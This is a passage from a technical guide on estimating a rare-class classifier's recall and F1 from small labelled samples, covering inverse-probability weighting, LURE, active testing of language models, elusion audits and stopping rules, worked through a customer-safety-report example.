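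Tian and colleagues don't report how much coverage the propensity scores gained over random selection, or how many more violating items they found. The method is plausible but has not been publicly tested. Its scores also cannot replace selection probabilities, because they are a model's guesses about whether items resemble the gold set, not the chances of selection that the sampler assigned. Selecting only the messages with the lowest propensity scores would rule out an estimate for the whole pool, as keyword search does.

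## Estimating a model's recall and F1 from an enriched sample

Only members of the class carry any information about a classifier's recall. If a random sample contains k safety reports and the classifier's true recall is R, the estimate of recall has a variance of R(1 − R)/k. On average, k is the number of labels n times the prevalence, which gives

variance of the recall estimate = R(1 − R) / (n × prevalence)

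*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) uses this formula to explain why random sampling becomes impractical for rare classes. The company's classifier has a recall of 80%. Estimating that recall with a standard error of five percentage points takes 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 64 safety reports. At a prevalence of 0.5%, finding 64 reports takes about 12,800 random labels, over 25 times the budget. If the company cared only about this pool and not about future messages, about 10,200 labels would be enough, because they would cover a fifth of the pool. With 500 random labels, the standard error is about 25 points.

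Accuracy takes far fewer labels to estimate than recall because its variance, accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n, has no prevalence term. About 170 random labels give a standard error of one percentage point. Estimating recall that precisely would take 1,600 safety reports, and the pool has only 250.

### Undoing the enrichment

Suppose the company labels 300 of the 1,000 flagged messages and 200 of the 49,000 others, picking at random within each group. On average, 12% of this sample are safety reports, against 0.5% of the pool. The raw counts give a recall of 99.7% and an accuracy of 52%, but the true figures are 80% and 98.3%. The raw F1 is 0.33, close to the true 0.32, but only because this classifier's F1 depends mostly on its false alarms.

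To repair the estimates, the company counts each flagged label 1,000/300 = 3.33 times and each of the others 49,000/200 = 245 times:

| | In the sample, on average | Weight | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged safety reports | 60 | 3.33 | 200 |
| Flagged ordinary messages | 240 | 3.33 | 800 |
| Missed safety reports | 0.2 | 245 | 50 |
| Other ordinary messages | 199.8 | 245 | 48,950 |

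The expected number of safety reports is back at 250. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that Pinterest uses, and its general form is

estimated total = Σ zᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the labelled items. πᵢ is the probability that item i was sampled, and zᵢ is whatever the company wants to add up, such as 1 for a missed report and 0 for anything else. Item i contributes zᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is zᵢ for any known πᵢ above zero.

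Recall and F1 are ratios of such totals. With Y = 1 for a safety report and F = 1 for a flagged message,

recall = Σ(YF/π) / Σ(Y/π)

F1 = 2 Σ(YF/π) / (Σ(Y/π) + Σ(F/π))

The expected totals give a recall of 200/250 = 80% and an F1 of 400/(250 + 1,000) = 0.32. The company already knows that the classifier flagged 1,000 messages, so it can use that number instead of estimating it with the last sum.

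A ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, but Marchant and Rubinstein prove that such ratios converge to the true value as labels accumulate. With 500 labels the company is far from that limit, because a sample usually contains no missed reports, and each one it does contain counts as 245.

### Drawing one item at a time

Active testing usually draws items one at a time, without replacement, and changes the chances as labels come in. An item's overall chance of being sampled therefore depends on the whole sequence of draws and is hard to calculate. *Levelled unbiased risk estimation*, or LURE, needs only the chance at each draw, which is easy to record. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced LURE, and Kossen and colleagues built their active testing on it.

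After each draw, one can estimate the total for the pool by adding up the items already labelled, which are known exactly, and the newest item divided by the chance of drawing it. Averaging these running estimates gives an earlier estimator called PURE, in which an item's weight depends partly on how early it came up. LURE removes that dependence. The item drawn at step t gets the weight

vₜ = 1 + (N − B)/(N − t) × (1/((N − t + 1) qₜ) − 1)

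where qₜ is the chance with which it came up at that step. There are N − t + 1 items left by then, so a uniform draw would have qₜ = 1/(N − t + 1), the bracket would be zero and the weight would be 1. An item that was likelier than that gets a smaller weight. The estimate is the average of the weighted values.

Suppose the company labels two messages from a pool of four. The classifier gets one of the four wrong, so its true error rate is 25%. At each draw, that message is three times as likely to be picked as any other message still in the pool.

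| Order of the draws | Chance | LURE weights | Unweighted error rate | LURE error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error, then a correct one | 50% | 0.67, 1 | 50% | 33% |
| A correct one, then the error | 30% | 1.33, 0.56 | 50% | 28% |
| Two correct ones | 20% | 1.33, 1.67 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all draws | | | 40% | 25% |

To estimate recall this way, the company would apply the weights to both sums in the ratio.

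### Selections without probabilities

Purificato and colleagues estimate performance with a simpler formula:

estimate = (1/B) Σ zᵢ / (N qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the chance that item i is drawn next. The formula is correct if every draw comes from the full pool, so that an item can be drawn more than once, and their proof assumes independent draws of this kind. But apart from the random baselines, their strategies score or rank the items and take the top ones, so qᵢ is 1 for the next item and 0 for every other item.

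With q = 1, each weight is 1/N, and a perfect classifier would have an estimated accuracy of 0.002% on the feedback pool. Setting q = 1/N makes every weight 1, so the estimate is a plain average over the items the strategy picked. No choice of weights can correct the estimate, because no labelled item can represent items that had no chance of selection. Farthest-point selection starts from a random item, so the chances of selection aren't strictly 0 or 1, but calculating them would mean rerunning the selection from every possible start, and many items would still have no chance.

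An enriched sample can give a meaningful estimate of recall and F1 if most items are drawn with probability proportional to their score and a small share uniformly at random. The sample then includes fewer of the top-ranked items.

Two other steps in the paper are flawed. To estimate recall, Purificato and colleagues divide the weighted number of true positives by the number of class members in the full test set. That number is available on a benchmark, but the company doesn't know its own, M. If a pilot put M between 30 and 900, recall could be anywhere from 22% to 100%. They fix the denominator because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. The resulting bias is real but shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas the calculation can't be done at all without M. (Their precision formula doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is the number of flagged items, which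 anyone can count.) As printed, the numerator of both formulas also lacks a factor of N/B. With 500 random labels, the company would get a numerator of about two true positives instead of 200, and a precision of 0.2%.

Purificato and colleagues also reject LURE because it can give accuracies above 100%. In their example, a classifier that gets every item right is tested with 450 labels from a pool of 500, and they calculate a LURE accuracy of 1.724. They use q = 1/N = 1/500 at every draw, but LURE is meant for drawing without replacement, where the uniform probability at step t is 1/(N − t + 1). With those probabilities every weight is exactly 1, as *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* points out, so the accuracy is also 1. With the same probabilities, Purificato and colleagues' own formula gives the perfect classifier a score of 55%.

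They have a point when the chances are unequal. In the last case of the four-message example, the weights average 1.5, so LURE would give an accuracy of 150%. Their own formula gives 137.5% for the same two draws. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as Pinterest does for prevalence, keeps an estimate between 0 and 100% but adds a small bias. Recall doesn't need this step because it is already a ratio of two sums with the same weights.

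### The best sample for F1

In Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, the question is which selection probabilities give the most precise F1 for a fixed number of labels. They had in mind cases where a model's training data are private or no longer resemble the items it has to classify, so that somebody has to label new test items. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, restate the answer. If P is the chance that an item belongs to the class and G is the classifier's true F1, the selection probability should be proportional to

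- √(P(1 − G)² + (1 − P)G²/4) for a flagged item;
- (G/2) × √P for any other item.

F1 leaves out true negatives, so an unflagged message can affect the score only if it is a missed report. Its selection probability therefore depends on P and falls to zero as P does. For the company, G is 0.32. A flagged message has a P of 20% and a weight of 0.336, and an unflagged one has a P of about 0.1% and a weight of 0.005, so the flagged message should be about 66 times as likely to be selected. A flagged message should be 660 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one with a P of one in 100,000. If all 49,000 unflagged messages had a P that low, they would get only 34 of the 500 labels in total.

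The weights the formula gives to flagged messages also depend on the classifier's F1. At an F1 of 0.32, a message that is certain to be a true positive gets a weight of 0.68, and one that is certain to be a false alarm gets 0.16. At an F1 of 0.8, the weights are 0.2 and 0.4, which favours false alarms instead.

For the company, the best split is 287 flagged and 213 unflagged messages, almost the same as the 300 and 200 above. The best split for estimating recall is very different. Its weights are (1 − R)√P for flagged items and R√P for the others, where R is recall, so at a recall of 80%, most of the labels should go to unflagged messages. The standard errors in this table come from a large-sample formula and are only a rough guide when a sample contains so few missed reports.

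| 500 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Safety reports found | Standard error of F1 | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 490 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Best for F1 | 287 | 213 | 58 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Best for recall | 33 | 467 | 7 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The best sample for estimating F1 gives an F1 estimate four times as precise as a random sample does, but a less precise estimate of recall. Even the best sample for estimating recall is hardly more precise than a random one. Almost all the uncertainty in recall comes from the 50 reports the model missed, and a yes/no flag doesn't show where they are among the 49,000 unflagged reports.

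A more detailed risk score can improve the estimate of recall. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed reports are among the 1,000 messages that scored just below the threshold. If the company sampled those messages more heavily, the best split of labels for estimating recall would give a standard error of 0.14, which random labelling would need about 1,550 labels to match. But if the classifier scores the missed reports as low as ordinary messages, as with the lamp that gave a child a shock, its scores can't improve the estimate, and it isn't safe to neglect the messages it confidently marks as negative.

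### Adapting the sample as labels arrive

Sawade and colleagues' formula needs P for every item and the F1 itself, neither of which anyone knows in advance. They filled in P with the classifier's own scores. Marchant and Rubinstein instead update their guesses during the test, a method they call adaptive importance sampling:

1. Sort the pool into 256 groups by classifier score, and use the scores as a first guess at the share of positives in each group.
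2. Work out the best selection probabilities from the current guesses, with a small floor so that no item that could matter has a probability of zero.
3. Draw a small batch, label it, and store each item's weight as it was at the moment of the draw.
4. Update the guesses and repeat from step 2. Neighbouring groups share information, so a positive in one group also raises the estimate for the groups next to it.

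The final estimate uses every label with its stored weight. The method works for accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and precision–recall curves, which show how precision and recall trade off as the threshold moves. The company could also reuse a sample drawn for one measure to estimate another, provided every item that matters to the second measure had some chance of selection. For example, a sample drawn only from flagged messages to estimate precision could not be used to estimate recall, because the positives the model missed had no chance of selection.

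Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven pools whose labels they already had. In the first four, each item is a pair of records, and the task is to decide whether both describe the same thing, such as a product listed in two shops' catalogues.

| Pool | Items | Positives | Positives in 2,000 random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abt-Buy (products) | 53,753 | 50 | 1.9 |
| Amazon-Google (products) | 676,267 | 200 | 0.6 |
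| DBLP-ACM (publications) | 53,946 | 20 | 0.7 |
| Restaurants | 149,747 | 45 | 0.6 |
| Card fraud | 85,443 | 147 | 3.4 |
| Car insurance claims | 178,564 | 6,500 | 73 |
| Tweets (sentiment) | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Marchant and Rubinstein used 2,000 labels to estimate a classifier's F1 on each pool, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. Their method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on every pool except DBLP-ACM. On Abt-Buy, which is similar in size to the feedback pool but has a fifth as many positives, the mean squared error of random sampling was at least ten times that of the methods that favoured likely positives. Stratified sampling in proportion to group size did about as badly. Precision–recall curves estimated from 5,000 random Abt-Buy labels varied so much that Marchant and Rubinstein call them "essentially useless".

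Random sampling was competitive on the pools with milder imbalance. This fits the variance formula, because a thousand positives are enough for a good estimate of recall however one finds them. The adaptive step mattered less than the uneven sampling itself. Fixed selection probabilities did about as well as adaptive ones where the classifier's scores were already a good guide.

These pools are the most relevant test of the method for the company because they include classes rarer than safety reports. However, 2,000 labels is four times the company's budget, and the published comparison uses F1, which missed positives often affect less than they affect recall.

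### Calibrating the scores

A classifier's scores are especially unreliable as probabilities when the class is rare, so Poms and colleagues correct them during sampling. Their method starts with ten labels and doubles the batch size each round. After each round, it uses isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts the classifier's score into the share of labelled items that were positive, requiring only that the share never falls as the score rises. It then uses the corrected scores in Sawade and colleagues' formula to draw the next batch. The final F1 estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the last few rounds.

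The tests used three image classifiers trained with few labels, on classes that make up at most 0.1% of the pool. The largest pool had over a million images from 1,000 categories, and each category was a separate yes-or-no task. With 100 labels, the variance of the estimated F1 was about 0.005, a standard error of 0.07. Some competing methods needed up to ten times as many labels to estimate it equally well. Using the uncorrected scores gave slightly less bias but a larger overall error. With fewer than 100 labels, correcting the scores but sampling at random was no better than plain random sampling, so the method needs both the corrected scores and its own way of sampling.

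Poms and colleagues also tested labelling only the highest-scoring items. On the pool of a million images, this was not competitive because it missed all the positives with lower scores. On a pool of 50,000, it overestimated F1 until the budget was large enough to cover most of the relevant images.

Their own method has a milder version of the same fault. In each round it considers only the highest-scoring part of the pool, which starts at six times the number of flagged items and grows by three times that number per round. For the company, that would be the top 6,000 messages in the first round and the top 18,000 in the fifth, after 310 labels, so a missed report ranked 30,000th could not have been selected by then. Poms and colleagues accept this bias because restricting the pool reduces the variance far more, and most true positives in their images do rank near the top. This is a poor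 trade-off for a company worried about unfamiliar kinds of danger, because the excluded reports are the ones that would lower the estimate of recall.

The method also estimates its variance from a single run. This variance estimate was slightly too low at the smallest sample sizes and close to the true value at larger ones. A team can use it to stop labelling once the estimated metric is precise enough, although the variance doesn't include any bias from the restricted pool.

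A sample drawn for one classifier can also be used to test another. When Poms and colleagues used each classifier's sample to test the other two, the mean squared error was at most twice that of a sample drawn for the classifier being tested. The three classifiers were similar, which probably helped. The company could reuse its labels to test an updated version of its classifier, but a classifier that works differently would miss different reports, few of which would be in the sample.

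Even a large random test set can give an imprecise F1 for a rare class. For one of the classifiers, Poms and colleagues calculated that 50,000 randomly chosen images would still leave a variance of 0.003 in the F1 of a typical category, a standard error of 0.055. The error is again large because there are few positives, only about 50 per category in a set of that size. The formula for recall gives almost the same standard error for 50 positives at 80% recall. Published scores for single rare classes therefore often carry an uncertainty of several points, even on widely trusted benchmarks.

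### Active testing of language models

Since 2025, most work on active testing has been about language models, where expert labels are expensive and running the model sometimes is too. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* estimates a model's average log loss, which penalises the model for giving the right answer a low probability. Its surrogate is a second language model shown a few labelled examples. The method draws items by expected loss and corrects the estimate with LURE, as Kossen and colleagues did, but it doesn't retrain the surrogate as labels arrive, which removes the largest share of the computation.

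Across four datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the estimate's error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for testing a model ten times its size. On a harder set of exam questions, a small surrogate from a different model family did particularly well, which fits the advice to use a surrogate that makes different mistakes.

The paper also shows how to estimate, from a single run, how far off the performance estimate is likely to be, by resampling the weighted losses. Its approximate 95% intervals for the size of this error contained the true value 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time from 100 labels on.

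Wrong labels caused the method's failure on film-review sentences. They do the most damage on items that both models are sure about, because such an item has a low selection probability and so gets a large weight, and the false label also gives it a large loss. The company's sample of 300 and 200 has the same weakness. If a reader mislabelled one ordinary message among the 200 as a safety report, the estimated size of the class would rise by 245 and the apparent recall would fall from 100% to 45%.

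The paper did not test a rare class. Its least common class was hate speech, at 11%, over 20 times the share of safety reports. It also estimated average loss, which, like accuracy, weights every item equally, so a good estimate of it gives little information about recall.

*Generative Active Testing* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that write out an answer. It turns each multiple-choice question into a true-or-false statement, because uncertainty about two questions is hard to compare when their answer options differ. The statement uses the model's second choice, the option most likely to expose a confident mistake. On two sets of medical questions and one of school science, the best sampling rule reduced the estimation error by about 40% compared with random sampling. Sampling by the model's raw uncertainty nearly doubled the error, since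 language models are often confident when they are wrong. None of the three experiments involved a rare class.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two versions of LURE adapted to written answers did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They blame the weights. When the surrogate is sure about an item that the tested model finds hard, the item has a small selection probability, and if it does come up, it dominates the estimate. Their alternative avoids individual weights:

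1. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning.
2. It sorts the questions into five groups by that measure.
3. It gives each group labels in proportion to its size times (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75), where p is how consistently the surrogate answers in that group.
4. People label a random sample within each group, and the method combines the group averages according to group size.

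Jerzy Neyman's classical rule divides labels among groups in proportion to group size times the standard deviation within the group. That standard deviation is unknown before labelling, so the method uses √(p(1 − p)) instead. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision, and 22.9% fewer on average.

The benchmarks were exam-style questions, again without a rare class, and the settings would suit one poorly. Since √(p(1 − p)) is never more than 0.5, the last factor lies between 0.75 and 1.25. No group can therefore get more than 1.67 times as many labels per item as another, whereas the best sample for estimating the company's F1 labels flagged messages at 66 times the rate of unflagged ones. The constant of 0.75 protects the estimate from a bad surrogate by keeping the sample close to random, but such a sample contains almost no examples of a rare class.

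### Correcting a cheap labeller

A company with a language model that can label the whole pool can use those labels in the estimate itself, as well as to guide the selection. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do this by adding a correction to LURE:

estimate = (1/B) Σ vₜ (ℓₜ − λ(gₜ − ḡ))

Here ℓₜ is the tested model's loss on the item according to the human label, gₜ is its loss according to the cheap label, and ḡ is the average of the cheap-label losses over the whole pool. The term in the inner bracket averages zero over the pool, so subtracting it adds no bias. When the cheap-label losses track the human-label losses, the subtraction also cancels much of the variation caused by which items were sampled. Setting λ to 0 gives LURE. The best λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times LURE's, where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore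 remove about four fifths of the variance.

The paper gives confidence intervals with a proof that they become valid as labels accumulate, which the resampling method for language models lacks. Its benchmarks include number-prediction tasks and two collections of images. On the images, plain LURE did worse than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses badly, and the corrected version did better than both in most settings. The experiments estimated the average loss over all the images, not the performance on any one class, and did not cover language models.

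Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how often to pay for a human label when a cheap one is available. If G is the cheap label, H the human one and π the chance of asking a human, each item contributes

G + (H − G)/π if a human labelled it, and G otherwise

The average of these contributions is unbiased as long as π is above zero for every item. The best π rises with the square root of the cheap labeller's expected squared error, so people more often label the items whose cheap labels are likely to be wrong.

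When a class is rare and people check a fixed random share of the items, cheap labels must be extremely accurate to help. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that they stop helping once their mean squared error reaches roughly the variance of the human labels. For safety reports, that variance is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.5%. A language model that wrongly marks 3% of ordinary messages is about 97% accurate, but its mean squared error is about 3%, six times that limit. Its labels become useful again if people concentrate their checks on the messages it marks, where nearly all of its mistakes are.

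Suppose the better language model from earlier marks 275 messages, 225 of them real reports, and misses 25. The company has people read all 275 and spends the other 225 labels on a random sample of the rest. The standard error of M is then about 74, compared with 158 for random labelling and 89 for the best sampling by the classifier's flags. The remaining error comes entirely from the 25 missed reports, since each label outside the marked messages stands for 221 messages.

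Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate an average rating. Recall is not an average rating, but the same labels can be used in the weighted ratio that estimates it. If the language model's misses are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier will have caught 20 of the 25 reports that the language model missed, and the standard error of recall will be about 0.12, half that of the best sample based on the flags. If all 25 are among the 50 reports that the classifier missed, the standard error goes back up to 0.24.

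## Estimating what was missed and deciding when to stop

The classifier's recall depends on the 50 safety reports it missed, which are among 49,000 unflagged messages. Labelling those messages at random will find about one report per thousand messages.

### The estimate from a single sample

With 300 flagged and 200 unflagged labels, the weighted estimate of the number of missed reports is correct on average, but the company draws only one sample. If the flagged part contains its usual 60 reports, which represent 200, the possible results are as follows.

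| Missed reports among the 200 | Share of samples | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0 | 100% |
| One | 17% | 245 | 45% |
| Two or more | under 2% | 490 or more | 29% or less |

The true recall is 80%, but no sample gives an estimate close to that. In about four out of five samples, the classifier appears to miss nothing.

Even if a random sample contains no missed reports, there may still be many. The *rule of three* gives a quick upper bound for a pilot that finds nothing. If n random labels contain no positives, the share of positives in the set they were drawn from is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 200 labels, the bound is 1.5%, or 735 of the 49,000 messages. If 735 reports were missed, recall would be 200/935, so the company can conclude only that recall is probably above 21%. This limit treats the 200 flagged reports as a known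 number. Allowing for uncertainty in that number lowers the limit to about 15%.

The next table shows how the limit rises with more labels, assuming that each sample contains the typical number of missed reports.

| Unflagged messages labelled | Missed reports found | Samples that contain none | Upper limit on missed reports | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 82% | 735 | 21% |
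| 1,000 | 1 | 36% | 230 | 47% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 12% | 152 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 100 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 10 | almost none | 79 | 72% |

With 1,000 or more labels, the typical estimate is close to 80%, but the limit stays well below it. Even with 10,000 labels, 20 times the company's budget, it could not rule out a recall as low as 72%.

Even a cleverer method would still need many of these labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from inside a selection put no limit on what it missed, because they would be the same even if every unselected item were positive. They also prove a minimum for audits that look outside the selection. Suppose the classifier missed nothing and the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that it missed fewer than 50 reports. A random audit of the unflagged messages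 has to label about 2,850 of them and find no safety reports. Any other method that nearly always succeeds in this case needs at least 880 labels on average, even if it uses earlier labels to choose the next message and already has the labels of all the flagged messages. They prove this by placing 50 reports at random among the unflagged messages and calculating how often an audit would miss all of them.

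### Checking the remainder

Lawyers have long used random audits of this kind. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents, and software often sorts the collection so that people read only part of it. The other side then wants to know whether the unread part contains relevant documents. *Elusion* is the share of the discarded documents that are relevant, and an elusion test estimates it from a random sample of them. *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the protocol used in an American antitrust case about broiler chickens. It combined 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. An expert then labelled all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

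Elusion can be low even when recall is low. The company's elusion is only 0.1%, yet the classifier misses a fifth of the safety reports. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for quoting margins of error as though they applied to recall. The usual samples of 385 and about 2,400 estimate a simple share to within five and two percentage points respectively. Two percentage points of the company's unflagged messages is 980 messages, nearly four times the number of safety reports in the pool.

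The same audit is far more useful when the class is larger. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. Of 500 sentences labelled from the selection, 100 are relevant, and of 300 labelled from the remainder, none are. These 800 labels certify a recall of at least 85%, because the selection must contain at least 4,983 relevant sentences and the remainder at most 853. One relevant sentence among those 300 would have lowered the certified recall to 79%, and two would have lowered it to 75%.

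A second score can help if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. Suppose a language model picks out 1,000 of the unflagged messages as suspicious, and these contain 30 of the 50 missed reports. The company splits its 200 labels for unflagged messages evenly between these and the other 48,000. It finds about three missed reports among the suspicious messages, each representing ten, so its typical estimate of recall drops from 100% to 87%, which is much closer to the truth. But in 96% of samples it finds none of the 20 missed reports in the larger group. With only 100 labels there, the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1,440 missed reports in that group alone, so the guarantee is weaker than it would be without the split.

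A floor on the selection probabilities, like the one in Pinterest's scheme, does little to ensure that any one sample includes a missed report. If the company uses 100 of its 500 labels on reports drawn uniformly from the whole pool, the chance that those 100 include a missed report is only about one in ten.

Telephone reports, which could help to estimate selection recall, can also test the classifier. If it flags 40 of 50 reports, its recall on them is 80%, with a 95% interval from 66% to 90%. That interval is nearly as narrow as the one from 10,000 random labels, and it costs almost nothing to get. But people may telephone mostly about fires and shocks, which the classifier probably recognises more easily than a vague complaint about a warm plug. Still, if the classifier flags only half of the telephone reports, its recall is almost certainly below 100%, whatever the labelled sample suggests.

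### Labelling only the highest scores

*Top-K selection* means labelling the K items with the highest scores. As with any sample of flagged messages, the estimated recall is 100% until K passes 1,000. If 20 of the 50 missed reports are among the next 500 messages, the estimate at K = 1,500 is 200/220, or 91%, and labelling that many messages takes three times the budget. The estimate falls to 80% only when somebody has labelled the last missed report, which could be near the bottom of the ranking.

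The error comes from treating every unlabelled message as ordinary. This is common in tests of search engines, where people usually ignore unjudged documents or assume they are irrelevant, as Rahman and colleagues note.

F1 also comes out too high, by an amount that depends on the classifier. If the company labels all 1,000 flagged messages, it gets an F1 of 0.33 instead of 0.32, a negligible error. A better classifier that flagged 250 messages, 200 of them correctly, would have a true F1 of 0.80, but labelling its top 250 would give 0.89. Top-K selection also has no random element, so the company can't use it to calculate a confidence interval.

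The calibrated importance sampling of Poms and colleagues also leaves out the low-scoring items, but it draws at random from the rest. Suppose the company restricts its sample to the top 6,000 messages, and 45 of the 50 missed reports are among them. If it labels 200 of the 5,000 unflagged messages in that range, each label stands for 25 messages instead of 245, and the standard error of the estimated number missed falls from 111 to 33. However, the company always overlooks the other five reports, which raises its estimate of recall from 80% to about 82%. The smaller standard error is worth this bias when most positives rank near the top, as in the images that Poms and colleagues used.

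If only 15 of the missed reports are in the top 6,000, estimated recall will be around 93%. The standard error will be even smaller, at 19 reports, because that range contains fewer reports to find, and nothing in the sample would reveal the problem.

### Stopping when two estimates agree

All of these calculations fix the number of labels in advance. Purificato and colleagues propose stopping early when the estimate seems to have settled:

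1. Select one item and label it.
2. Calculate the model's score on all the items labelled so far, as a plain average.
3. Calculate the inverse-probability-weighted score from the same labels.
4. Stop if the two scores differ by less than 0.01. Otherwise, return to step 1.

With a budget of 1,000 labels, the Agreement strategy stopped after 50 film reviews from the IMDB collection and after 100 question-and-answer pairs from QNLI. The surrogate strategy stopped after 200 reviews and 400 pairs.

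The rule compares two calculations on the same labels, so both can be wrong in the same way. A random sample of fifty labels has a 60% chance of containing no examples of a 1% class, and a 78% chance of containing none of the company's safety reports. If the company used a sample with no safety reports to test a classifier that never flags anything, both scores would be 100% and the rule would stop the test, even though the classifier's recall is zero.

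With uniform random selection, every weight is 1, so the two scores are identical and the rule should stop after the first label. Yet Purificato and colleagues report that random selection on QNLI never met the stopping condition within 1,000 labels. They most likely measured a different gap, between the estimate and the score on the fully labelled test set. They describe their stopping points as where the "estimation error" fell below 0.01, and elsewhere they use that term for the gap from the full test set.

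The arithmetic fits this explanation. For a model with accuracy a, the average gap between its accuracy on n random labels and on the full set is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n), or slightly less when n is a large part of the set. The tested model was right on 96.2% of IMDB, so the gap there should fall to 0.01 after about 230 labels. Purificato and colleagues report 250 for stratified random selection. On QNLI the model was right only 50.7% of the time, so the gap should take about 1,200 labels to fall that far, which is more than the budget. One figure fits less well. Their costs imply that plain random selection stopped after 100 labels on IMDB, although the gap averaged over ten runs could have dipped that early by chance. If they did measure the gap this way, the savings they report don't apply to a real project, because nobody can calculate that gap without labelling the whole test set.

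### Stopping with a guarantee on recall

Document review researchers have studied when to stop for much longer. In *technology-assisted review*, a classifier ranks documents, people read the ones most likely to be relevant, and the classifier keeps learning from their decisions. Medical researchers screen studies for systematic reviews in the same way. The readers want to stop once they have found, say, 80% of the relevant documents, but they don't know how many there are.

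One common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row. If the company had missed 50 safety reports and read its unflagged messages in random order, the first 200 would contain no safety report 82% of the time, so a run of that length is weak evidence that few reports remain. Another common practice is to repeat an elusion test until it passes. With the same 50 reports missed, a test on 200 random messages also passes 82% of the time, and at least one of two such tests passes 97% of the time, even if no more reports are found between them.

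Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain why it is also wrong to stop the first time an estimate of recall reaches the target. Estimates fluctuate, so readers tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too high. In the paper's simplest example, every document is relevant and the target is 50%. If the readers track recall with a random sample of ten documents and stop when they have come across five of those ten, their true recall averages about 45%.

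Their own rule, the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound, avoids this by fixing the stopping point before the review starts:

1. Choose a recall target t and a confidence level, such as 80% and 95%.
2. Label random documents until the sample contains r relevant ones.
3. Find the smallest j for which Σ C(r, i) tⁱ (1 − t)^(r − i), summed over i from 0 to j − 1, is at least the confidence level.
4. Review the collection in any order, and stop on reaching the j-th of the r sampled documents.

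For a target of 80% recall at 95% confidence, the smallest workable r is 14, and j is then also 14. If the readers had found less than 80% of the relevant documents, the chance that all 14 were among them would be below 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. With 13, the chance could be as high as 5.5%, which is over the 5% limit. With a larger sample, the readers can stop before finding all r documents.

The company can use the same numbers to test its classifier. It collects r random safety reports and certifies a recall of 80% if the classifier flags at least j of them. The table shows how many randomly drawn reports the company must label on average to do this at different prevalences, and how often a classifier with a true recall of 90% would pass.

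| Random reports (r) | Misses allowed (r − j) | Labels at 10% | Labels at 1% | Labels at 0.5% | Labels at 0.1% | Chance of passing with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 140 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 14,000 | 23% |
| 30 | 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 | 41% |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 62% |
| 158 | 23 | 1,580 | 15,800 | 31,600 | 158,000 | 97% |

At the company's prevalence of 0.5%, the smallest test needs more than five times as many labels as the budget allows, and a classifier that is good enough to pass usually fails it. With 500 random labels, the company might find three safety reports. If the classifier flagged all three, the company could certify a recall of at least 37%. The rule also assumes correct labels. With r = 14, the classifier will probably fail if a reader mislabels even one ordinary message as a safety report.

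In document review too, the smallest sample often increases the total work. Lewis and colleagues ran their rule 100 times on each of nine categories of news articles. In one medium-frequency category, the longest run with 14 relevant documents in the sample took 14 times as much reviewing as the longest run with 30, because the readers had to go on until they found the last of the 14. In the rarest category they discuss, with a prevalence of 0.24%, the smallest sample required the least reviewing. Finding each relevant document by random sampling there meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the classifier found the whole class quickly.

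Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, instead use a statistical test, stopping when the documents found so far make recall below the target implausible. Their method changes how documents are selected, which Lewis and colleagues see as a practical obstacle because users can't alter most commercial review software.

If the company is choosing a threshold for its classifier, it can test several, each at the full 5% error rate, using a procedure that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe. The company fixes the candidate thresholds and the largest acceptable number of missed reports before it looks at any audit label. It then tests the threshold that flags the most messages, moves to the next stricter one if the test passes, and stops at the first failure. This works because the company can go wrong only by passing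 the first threshold that misses too many reports, and it tests that threshold at most once. If it changes the classifier after seeing the audit, it needs fresh labels to test the new version.

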